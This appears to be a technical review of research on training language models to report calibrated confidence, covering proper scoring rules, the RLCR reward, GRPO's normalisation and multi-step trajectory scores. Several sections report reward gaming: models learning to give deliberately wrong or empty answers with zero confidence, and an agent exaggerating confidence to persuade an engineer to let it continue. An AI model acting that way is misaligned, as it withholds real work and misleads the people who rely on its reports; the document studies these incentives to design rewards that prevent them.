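# Training language models to report calibrated confidence over multi-step interactions

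## Confidence reports, scoring rules and the multi-step question

A confidence report is a probability that a language model states about its own work, such as a 72% chance that an answer is right or that a task will succeed. Researchers can train models to give better reports by rewarding them according to a scoring rule, a formula from forecasting theory that turns the stated probability and the later outcome into a score. The theory for a single report on a single answer is decades old, and its conditions are clear. Language models now also work as agents that act over many steps, call tools such as a code runner or a search engine, and read the results. An agent may report its confidence many times during one task while its actions are still affecting the outcome, and the old theory does not obviously cover that case.

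*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example in which a software engineer asks how likely an AI coding agent is to fix an error in a login service. The estimate is 72% before any code exists, 78% partway through the work and 92% once the patch is complete. When the engineer asks for another review with instructions to look for bugs, the estimate is still 85%. The patch fails. At these points the engineer must decide whether to hand over the task, let the agent continue, accept the patch or ask for another review, with little but the estimate to go on.

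The estimates there came from separate copies of the model that did the coding. Over 100 software problems, copies of GPT-5.2-Codex that reviewed finished patches estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the patches worked. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself to estimate its chance of success after every tool call. Every Claude Sonnet model they tested grew more overconfident on average as the task went on. Newer models are still overconfident. On one set of command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 to 38 percentage points, with GLM-5.2 the least overconfident and Qwen3.5-9B the most.

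Confidence reports can inform different decisions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) considers whether to let the agent continue, have it verify something first, or call in a human. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a flight-booking agent that must either finalise a reservation or ask the customer about dates, budget and layovers.

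In all these cases the useful number is the probability that the whole task succeeds. Hathidara writes it as P(Y = 1 | hₜ), where Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and hₜ is everything in the interaction up to step t. This differs from the probability that the current step is right, and multiplying the step probabilities together does not give it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with an agent that takes two steps whose success depends on the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is the right report for each. The task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. The product of the two reports is 25% in both cases.

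### What a scoring rule pays

A scoring rule is a function S(r, y) that pays a report r once the outcome y has arrived, with y = 1 for success and y = 0 for failure. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, first stated the general property clearly in 1956. Many recent authors write scores as penalties. With the opposite sign, which suits training by reward, higher is better, and the three standard rules are:

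- Brier score: S(r, y) = −(r − y)²
- Log score: S(r, 1) = ln r and S(r, 0) = ln(1 − r)
- Spherical score: S(r, 1) = r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) and S(r, 0) = (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²)

A reporter who believes that success has probability p expects the score E(r, p) = p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0) from reporting r. The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. For example, a rule that gives 1 when the report is on the correct side of one half, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. At a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected score as 0.7, so the reporter has no incentive to report 0.7 rather than either of them.

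Take a belief of 0.7 and the Brier score. An honest report loses 0.09 if the task succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, which averages to −0.21. A report of 0.9 loses only 0.01 on success but 0.81 on failure, and the average is −0.25. The expected scores for a few reports, with an absolute-error rule, −|r − y|, for comparison, are:

| Report, at belief 0.7 | Brier | Log | Spherical | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
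| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | **−0.21** | **−0.61** | **0.76** | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.73 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 | **−0.30** |

The absolute-error rule, an obvious way to reward reports "close to" outcomes, gives the highest expected score to a report of 1 whenever the model's belief is above one half, and to a report of 0 whenever it is below. A model that learned to maximise this score would report only 0s and 1s, except when its belief was exactly one half.

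All the strictly proper rules have the same geometry. Savage described it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a general version. Leaving aside some technicalities about infinite scores, a rule for a yes-or-no event is strictly proper exactly when there is a strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1 with

E(r, p) = G(r) + G′(r)(p − r).

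Here G′(r) is the slope of G at r (at a kink, any slope that keeps the line from rising above the curve works). As a function of p, the right-hand side is a straight line that touches the curve G at r. Setting r = p gives E(p, p) = G(p), so G(p) is the expected score of an honest reporter with belief p. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so any dishonest report has a lower expected score.

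The size of the shortfall is the misreporting cost:

G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

This is the shortfall in expected score when a reporter with belief p reports r. On a graph of G, it is the vertical gap at p between the curve and its tangent at r. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and the shortfall is (r − p)², which gives the 0.04 difference between −0.21 and −0.25 above. (Gneiting and Raftery sum the Brier score over both outcomes, which doubles these values.) For the log score, the shortfall is p·ln(p/r) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

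The best report is therefore the same under all three rules, but the penalty for a given error differs. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.54 at a belief of 0.5 and reporting 0.99 at a belief of 0.95 each add an expected penalty of 0.0016. Under the log score, the first adds about 0.003 and the second about 0.041, roughly thirteen times as much. Near the honest report, the penalty is small under all three rules because the curve stays close to its tangent. Shading a report by five percentage points adds 0.0025 under the Brier score. Honest reporting is still optimal when only the score matters, but a modest gain from elsewhere could outweigh so small a penalty.

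### Honest, calibrated and informative reports

People use the word "calibrated" for at least three properties, and a reporter can have one without the others.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, meaning that the report equals the belief, but an honest report can still express a bad belief. A reviewer that sincerely gives 73% to patches that work 35% of the time is honest and badly wrong. In training, however, the outcomes come from the world, so the average score depends on how often success actually follows a given history. Hathidara makes this explicit: given the history, the expected Brier score falls short of its maximum by (c − p)², where c is the report and p the actual probability of success. Training on the score should therefore improve both the report and whatever underlies it. Whether a language model has beliefs separate from what it says is a further question. *Incentivizing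 honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) assumes that one can ascribe beliefs, which is enough for much of the theory.

Confidence reports are calibrated in the statistical sense if, among all the cases with a report of r, a fraction r succeed. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, one sorts the reports into groups (often ten, of equal width), takes the gap between the average report and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The value depends somewhat on how one draws the groups, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

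Discrimination is how well confidence reports separate successes from failures. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher report than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

An agent that solves 35 of 100 tasks and reports 35% every time has an ECE of zero, because its reports match its success rate. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie, so its reports don't help an engineer choose which patches to check. If it instead reports 60% on fifty tasks, of which it solves 30, and 10% on the other fifty, of which it solves 5, its ECE is still zero but its AUROC rises to 0.77. An agent can also rank its successes above its failures perfectly but be poorly calibrated. If the same agent reports 90% on its 35 successes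 and 80% on its 65 failures, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is above 0.5.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It averages −0.2275 for the agent that always reports the base rate, −0.165 for the one that sorts its tasks into two groups, and about −0.42 for the one that ranks its tasks perfectly but reports absurd numbers. Lin and colleagues cite Murphy's 1973 decomposition, which splits the score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on the base rate. The credit accounts for the 0.0625 difference between the first two agents' scores.

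An agent's confidence estimates can be well calibrated and still barely distinguish successes from failures. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the post-patch estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex with a fitted curve, ECE fell to 0.01. Such a curve preserves the order of the estimates as long as it rises, so it would not improve the AUROC, which was 0.58 before rescaling, not far above chance. They also found that the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through its tasks to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell by nearly as much on the tasks that failed as on those that succeeded. At the later point the AUROC was 0.52, so using the estimates to decide which runs to stop would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

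### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible output given the history. The model produces outputs, a program computes a numerical reward for them, and an update to the model's weights makes outputs that led to high reward more probable and the others less so. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, though some versions discount later rewards. An episode is one whole interaction, from first prompt to final outcome. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older training of language models, where an episode was a single output, with the training of agents, where an episode runs over many steps and the agent's actions affect what it sees next. Often the only reward comes at the end, as in *Multiscale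 Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm that runs several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of six attempts succeed, and success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47. The two successes count as +1.41 and the four failures as −0.71. If all six attempts get the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, a weakness that *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) addresses. A scoring rule is easy to add to the reward. Suppose two attempts fail, one after a confidence report of 0.9 and the other after a report of 0.2. Their Brier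 scores are −0.81 and −0.04, so the comparison moves the model towards the lower report on similar tasks.

With one answer and one report, the return is the report's score plus, usually, a reward for being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 on a question-answering task. In a longer episode, the return adds up many scores and whatever the actions earn, and the update favours anything that raises the total. A proper scoring rule gives the honest report the best expected score on a single event, with everything else held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the standard theory also assumes the prediction doesn't influence the event. In the example of the login error, very little is fixed, because the engineer may act on the report. Reporting 0.9 where 0.7 is right worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04.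 If the higher number persuades the engineer to let the run continue, and continuing adds 0.1 in expected reward, exaggerating raises the expected return.

Economists call a reward scheme incentive compatible when honest reporting is the reporter's best strategy. A strictly proper scoring rule is incentive compatible for a single report. The multi-step question is whether it remains so over a whole episode, when the model reports many times, acts between reports, and can affect what it is asked next.

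## One answer and one report: what training on scoring rules achieves

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being correct therefore earns p on average. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being correct earns more on average than "I don't know", so a model that maximises this reward always guesses. If the model also states a confidence, it doesn't affect the reward. Reporting 5% earns the same as reporting 99%, so this reward doesn't train the model to report its confidence accurately.

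In practice, the reported confidence is near the top of the scale. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two separate paragraphs. The trained model answered 63.0% correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always reported 100% would have the same ECE and AUROC, and nearly all of this model's reports were between 90% and 100%. The model was also overconfident before training, with an accuracy of 39.7% and an ECE of 0.53. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell because its accuracy rose closer to its confidence, which was too high both before and after training. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

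### Paying for the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues' alternative is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. Their theorem has two parts:

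- For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct.
- Among answers with honest reports, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

Both follow from one line of algebra. The expected Brier score of a report q is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)², and the correctness reward adds p:

E[R] = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

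Only the last term contains q, and it is zero when q = p, which proves the first part. An honest report therefore earns p², which increases with p, proving the second part. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36, and one with an 80% chance earns 0.64.

The second part needs proof because a scoring rule alone does not have this property. An honest reporter's expected Brier score is −p(1 − p), which is the same for an answer sure to be wrong and one sure to be right. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration with zero accuracy.

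Adding the correctness reward fixes this, but it also changes how much the expected reward rises as the model improves. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 under correctness alone but only 0.03 under RLCR. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 under RLCR. So RLCR gives a weaker incentive than correctness alone to get better at questions the model usually fails, although the accuracy figures below show little sign of harm.

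### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so that training would include questions the model could not reliably answer. On test questions with both paragraphs, RLCR reached an accuracy of 62.1%, against 63.0% for training on correctness alone. Its ECE was 0.03 against 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.69 against 0.50. In a separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 against 0.26 and an accuracy of 72.7% against 72.9%.

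RLCR also prompts the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before giving a number, which might account for some of the gain. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose to 0.09. When the model trained on correctness alone wrote the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reward.

A simpler method does nearly as well on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the outputs of the model trained on correctness alone, which answers were right. The classifier had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. However, the method needs a second large model, and the classifier transferred less well from HotpotQA to other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.58 against 0.68 for RLCR.

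All these methods are less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21 on the six other datasets, and the one trained on mathematics had 0.25 outside mathematics. Those errors are about half as large as those from correctness-only training, but still too large for anyone to rely on a stated 80%. They are consistent with the theorem, which only identifies the report that earns the most reward on a given question. A model can learn to make that report on the training questions without learning to judge its chances on others. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidences in the different answers. Outside HotpotQA, the sums often exceeded 100%, even though only one answer could be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to a model that lists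 several candidate answers at once, with a confidence for each. When only one answer can be correct, an added reward keeps the total at or below 100%.

Results also vary by model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with correctness-only training, while Qwen3-8B had 0.23 and 0.36, respectively.

### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

It seems natural to replace the Brier score in RLCR with the log score, since for any given answer the honest report would still be best. The expected reward of an honest report, however, becomes

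p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) = p − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its uncertainty that is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at one half. At p = 0.6 the entropy is 0.67, so an honest attempt earns about −0.07. An answer that the model knows to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns exactly 0. Unless the model has at least a 65% chance of being right, it does better to answer wrongly on purpose and report that it has done so.

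The table gives the expected reward of an honest report under four reward functions. The case with the doubled Brier term comes from *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

| Chance of being correct | Correctness only | With Brier (RLCR) | With doubled Brier | With log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
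| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues give a condition that separates safe combinations from unsafe ones. Let λ be the reward for a correct answer. An honest report then earns λp + G(p), where G is the convex curve from the previous section. The slope of G at p is S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), so better answers never earn less as long as

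S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) ≤ λ for every p.

For any reported confidence p, the scoring rule must not favor a wrong answer over a right one by more than the reward for being correct. Under the Brier score, a wrong answer's advantage is 1 − 2p. This is never more than 1, so RLCR's correctness reward of 1 is just large enough. Under the log score, the advantage is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite correctness reward λ is enough. Clipping reports to between 0.001 and 0.999 bounds the log score, but λ would then have to be at least about 6.9.

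A bounded scoring rule is therefore not enough, because its weight also matters. The doubled Brier term is bounded, but with a correctness reward of 1 it makes deliberate failure the better choice below p = 0.5. Tan and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards in which the bonus for correctness can depend on the confidence. Suppose the reward is proper, and higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one. Then only one more condition is needed to keep deliberate failure from being the better choice, which is that at a confidence close to 0, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition with equality.

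### Whether models exploit it

Damani and colleagues built a small task to test whether a model would learn to fail on purpose. The model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw, but it may also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the log score in the reward, the model gave the invalid answer nearly every time and its accuracy was 0. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log score still reached 59.5% accuracy, slightly below RLCR's, and Damani and colleagues concluded that the problem may not arise in practice on many datasets.

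Tan and colleagues found that it does arise, mostly on hard questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random, so that some questions lack the text they depend on. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| With Brier (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| With doubled Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
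| With log | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

With the doubled Brier term, the model gave about a sixth fewer correct answers on easy questions and fewer than half as many on hard ones. The log score, which has the higher break-even point, reduced correct answers even more at every level of difficulty. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the sources were left in place, the log score lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, from 65.7% to 64.7%. The two papers probably disagree largely because Damani and colleagues measured the log version's accuracy on questions with all the necessary paragraphs, where the model had a good chance of being right and less to gain from giving up.

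On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. The incentive alone doesn't explain this drop, because the model would have received more reward by still answering the problems it could usually solve. Once a model has learned to give up on most questions, it produces few real attempts for training to reinforce.

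The remedy is to change the reward. In most of Tan and colleagues' runs, RLCR's weighting and a log score multiplied by about 0.19 both kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The scaled log score meets the condition for every confidence above 1/203, and Tan and colleagues suggest clipping confidences at that value to close the remaining gap.

They also compared several rewards that all meet the condition but differ in how they penalise errors. The Brier score penalises a report 20 points too high as much as one 20 points too low, while other strictly proper rules penalise one direction more than the other. If a model learned exactly how likely it was to be correct, the choice of rule would make no difference, because the same report has the best expected score under every rule. In the experiments, however, rules that penalised overstatement less generally left models more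 overconfident. The trend held across three small models, with one exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers.

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score but avoids the problem differently, by training only the confidence report. The model first writes its answer, which training treats as fixed, so the model can't raise its score by choosing a worse one. In a separate step, it gives a confidence from 0 to 10 and is rewarded for that report. The score is clipped so that a confident mistake has a large but finite penalty. The coarse scale does little harm because, with a proper score, the best available report is one of the two values on either side of the model's actual confidence.

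They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations did slightly better on ECE, at 0.019, but worse on AUROC, at 0.82.

The model then answered questions from other fields without further training. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE was 0.115, against 0.448 for the original model, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, ECE did not improve (0.293 against 0.282), though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. In another test, a model trained to judge single answers had to judge each of several answers to a question. Its ECE was 0.18, against 0.53 for the original model and about 0.1 for a model trained on that format. The training on trivia evidently carried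 over in part, and it improved the ranking of answers more consistently than the level of confidence. Results also varied by model on TriviaQA itself, where two Qwen2.5 models still had ECEs of 0.13 and 0.15 after training, despite AUROCs of about 0.9.

When the answer is held fixed, the confidence reward can no longer improve it. Damani and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with the Brier score, starting from their model trained on correctness and updating only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was fairly good at 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that the correctness-trained model was a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers may help each other.

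### When the reward is right and training still goes wrong

A model that gives up under the log score is doing what the formula rewards. This is a failure of the incentive, and a better training algorithm would only produce the same behaviour sooner. Training can also fail when the reward is sound, if the updates don't move the model towards honest reports even though those would score higher. Fixing this failure of optimisation requires a change in the training procedure, and replacing one proper score with another may not help.

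The clearest example comes from GRPO's division of rewards by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied it on events that are partly random, with the log score as the reward. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO trained the model to report the highest value available, 99%, for every event more likely than not, and the lowest, 1%, for the rest. They then trained Qwen3-4B on laboratory results to predict whether switching off a given gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.29 with GRPO, but at most 0.04 with GRPO without the division or with either of two other algorithms.

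A small example with the Brier score shows how the division does this. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance and that the model makes two attempts, one reporting 0.7 and the other 0.8. If the event happens, the scores are −0.09 and −0.04, so the higher report is 0.025 above the group mean. If it doesn't happen, the scores are −0.49 and −0.64, and the higher report is 0.075 below the mean. On average the higher report loses, as it should:

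0.7 × 0.025 − 0.3 × 0.075 = −0.005.

Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into 1. The higher report now gains 1 in 70% of cases and loses 1 in 30%, for an average of +0.4, so the update moves the model towards overconfidence. The Brier score is proper because it gives a large penalty for a confident mistake, and the division has removed that penalty. Much the same happens whenever a model's reports on a question are close together, as they tend to be later in training. The effect resembles that of the absolute-error rule.

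*AlphaBet* (2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. The division leaves the best report unchanged only if the scores vary equally under every outcome. Otherwise it shifts the best report, though not always towards overconfidence. Subtracting the group mean without the division avoids this problem. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already done this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a model to forecast real events, and Damani and colleagues followed them. RLCR's good results therefore depend on a change to the standard algorithm as well as on the theorem.

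Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report another case in which a proper score made calibration worse. Their model estimates, during an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball will win. This forecast is the model's whole output, so there is no separate answer to mark correct or incorrect. The only evidence about the forecast is the result of one game, and the reward was the Brier score against that result. They attribute the worse calibration to the noise in a single result and to the effect of the updates on the model's written reasoning.

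The noise doesn't change which report scores best on average, but it can hide which one does. In the example of reports of 0.7 and 0.8, if the true probability is 0.7, the honest report scores better by 0.01 on average. But the exaggerated report scores 0.05 higher in the 70% of games that the team wins, and the honest report scores 0.15 higher in the other 30%. The honest report's average advantage becomes as large as the typical error in measuring it only after about 84 independent games. Singh and colleagues therefore replace the single result with the share of past games that teams won from similar situations. If that share is 70%, the report of 0.7 scores higher every time.

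Training damages the reasoning because each update applies to the whole output. If a poor argument happens to end in a number that scores well, training reinforces the argument too. Singh and colleagues found that the reasoning became incoherent, and they prevented this either by having the model give a number without reasoning or by leaving the reasoning out of the update. With the new target and no written reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market.

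Their target has its own limits. It rewards the model for matching an estimate, whatever the model believes. If the record of past situations leaves out an injury to a key player, a model that knows about the injury gets a lower reward if it takes the injury into account. The target also requires many comparable past cases, and as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, grouping cases by similarity still leaves some noise in the estimate. Football has a long record of similar situations, but many events people want forecast happen only once.

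Training on single outcomes can still improve calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events, each with one yes-or-no outcome. They used GRPO without the division and updated the whole output, including the reasoning. With each of the five strictly proper rules they tried, ECE on new questions fell below the original model's 0.110. This shows that noisy outcomes and updates to the reasoning don't always ruin calibration. But the two studies differ in model, task and data, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered.

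The five rules reduced ECE by different amounts. Training with the log score lowered it to 0.043 and training with the Brier score lowered it to 0.057, but a rule that concentrates its penalties on errors near 50% reached only 0.095. Fewer than three in ten of the events happened, so many forecasts should have been low, where that rule penalises errors only lightly. AUROC changed much less, from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751, so the models became only slightly better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Most of the gains came from correcting the level of the forecasts.

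## Repeated reports about one final outcome

In the simplest multi-step case, an agent may report its confidence dozens of times during a long task, but every report is about whether the task succeeds in the end. The guarantee for a single report then extends to the whole sequence, under conditions that we can list exactly.

The correct report at step t, written qₜ, is P(Y = 1 | hₜ), the probability of eventual success given the history. In principle, one could measure it by restoring the interaction to step t, letting the same agent finish the task many times, and taking the fraction of successes. Hathidara prefers this target to the probability that the current step is correct, because a long task usually has many valid routes and so no single correct next step. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a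 robot that learns from people who open and close the gripper at random while moving an empty arm. The robot will be very uncertain whether to open or close the gripper when its arm is empty, but neither choice affects whether it completes the task.

### Why correct reports do not drift

Suppose the correct report is now 0.6 and the agent is about to run a test. A pass will raise the probability of success and a failure will lower it. The average of the two new values, weighted by how likely each result is, must be 0.6:

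E[qₜ₊₁ | hₜ] = qₜ.

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Correct reports can rise or fall by any amount, but their expected change given the history is zero. If the agent expects its report to average 0.7 after the test, it should already report 0.7.

Over many tasks, the average correct report equals the success rate at every step. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and those two averages can't both match the success rate.

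Drift is normal, however, when episodes are sorted by outcome. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' final stated confidence was 15 points above its earlier average on successful runs and 6 points below it on failed ones. Correct reports would also diverge like this, because the sorting uses information that the agent didn't have at the time. Across all runs, though, the rises and falls should roughly cancel, which here requires a success rate of about 29%. At a higher success rate, the reports would rise predictably on average.

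*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns the martingale property into a test that needs no outcomes. A second model reads a model's belief at the beginning and end of its reasoning, and a regression checks whether the first belief predicts the change. The slope should be zero. Across forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers, slopes were commonly positive, so models that began by leaning one way tended to lean further that way. Random errors in reading the first belief would push the slope below zero, so they can't explain this result. Where outcomes were available, forecasts were less accurate when slopes were larger. However, a slope of zero doesn't make reports good, since an agent that always reports the base rate shows no drift either.

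### A proper score for the whole sequence

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score every report against the final outcome and add up the results. Their Trajectory Proper Score for n reports is

TPS = w₁S(r₁, Y) + w₂S(r₂, Y) + … + wₙS(rₙ, Y),

where S is any strictly proper scoring rule and the weights are positive numbers that the evaluator chooses. By default they give early reports more weight, since an early error can affect more of the later decisions. For three steps, the default weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

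Their theorem states that the expected score is highest when rₜ = qₜ at every step, and only then. The proof reduces the sequence to single reports:

1. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so one can treat each step separately. This holds even though the reports depend on one another and share an outcome.
2. Take one step and one particular history hₜ. Success now has probability qₜ, and the agent chooses rₜ knowing only the history. This is the single-report problem, so the misreporting cost Cₜ = E[S(qₜ, Y) − S(rₜ, Y) | hₜ] is at least zero, and it equals zero only if rₜ = qₜ.
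3. Averaging over histories, multiplying by the weights and adding up the steps gives the total expected loss from misreporting, w₁E[C₁] + … + wₙE[Cₙ].
4. No term is negative, so no other sequence of reports beats the correct one. If the total is zero, every term must be zero because every weight is positive. The reports are then correct in every history that can occur.

An agent that repairs software might report its confidence three times: after reading the bug report, after looking for the cause, and after testing its patch.

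| Step | What the agent knows | Share of episodes | Correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bug report only | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Likely cause found | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | No cause found | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Cause found, trial run passes | 3/8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Cause found, trial run fails | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | No cause found, trial run passes | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | No cause found, trial run fails | 3/8 | 0.1 |

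The average correct report is 0.5 at each step. In one episode in eight, the correct reports are 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.5. With the Brier score, correct reports earn −0.25 on average at the first step, −0.16 at the second and −0.13 at the third, for a weighted total of −0.20. An agent that adds 0.1 to every correct report scores 0.01 less than correct reports at each step, for a total of −0.21. An agent that reports 0.5 throughout totals −0.25. Its first report is correct, but it scores 0.09 less at the second step and 0.12 less at the third because it ignores what it has learned.

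Francis-Meretzki and colleagues reached the same target from reinforcement learning. With the Brier score, the best predictor is the policy's value function, which is the expected final reward from each point onward, so established methods for estimating value functions can train confidence predictors. The obvious method compares each report with the final outcome, but temporal-difference learning compares each report with the next one and only the last report with the outcome. The martingale property justifies this, because the next correct report equals the current one on average and usually varies less than the outcome.

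The experiments used models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. One small predictor took only the probabilities of the robot's actions as input. On unfamiliar tasks, temporal-difference training reduced this predictor's mean squared error in all five settings, from 0.344 to 0.192 in the best case and from 0.206 to 0.197 in the worst. Among predictors that used the models' internal activations, the training helped in ten of twelve comparisons. The baselines were trained on log loss and the new versions on squared error, so the change of target may not account for the whole gain. The method treats the next report as a fixed target. If a model were instead rewarded for agreeing with its own next report, it could get much of that reward by never changing its report.

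### Four premises

The proof depends on four premises:

- **Fixed weights.** The evaluator sets the weights in advance, and they depend on neither the reports nor the outcome.
- **A fixed policy.** The reports forecast the success of one policy, and the score doesn't change how that policy acts.
- **No influence.** The reports change neither the later history nor the outcome.
- **No other payment.** Nothing else that the reporter earns depends on what it reports.

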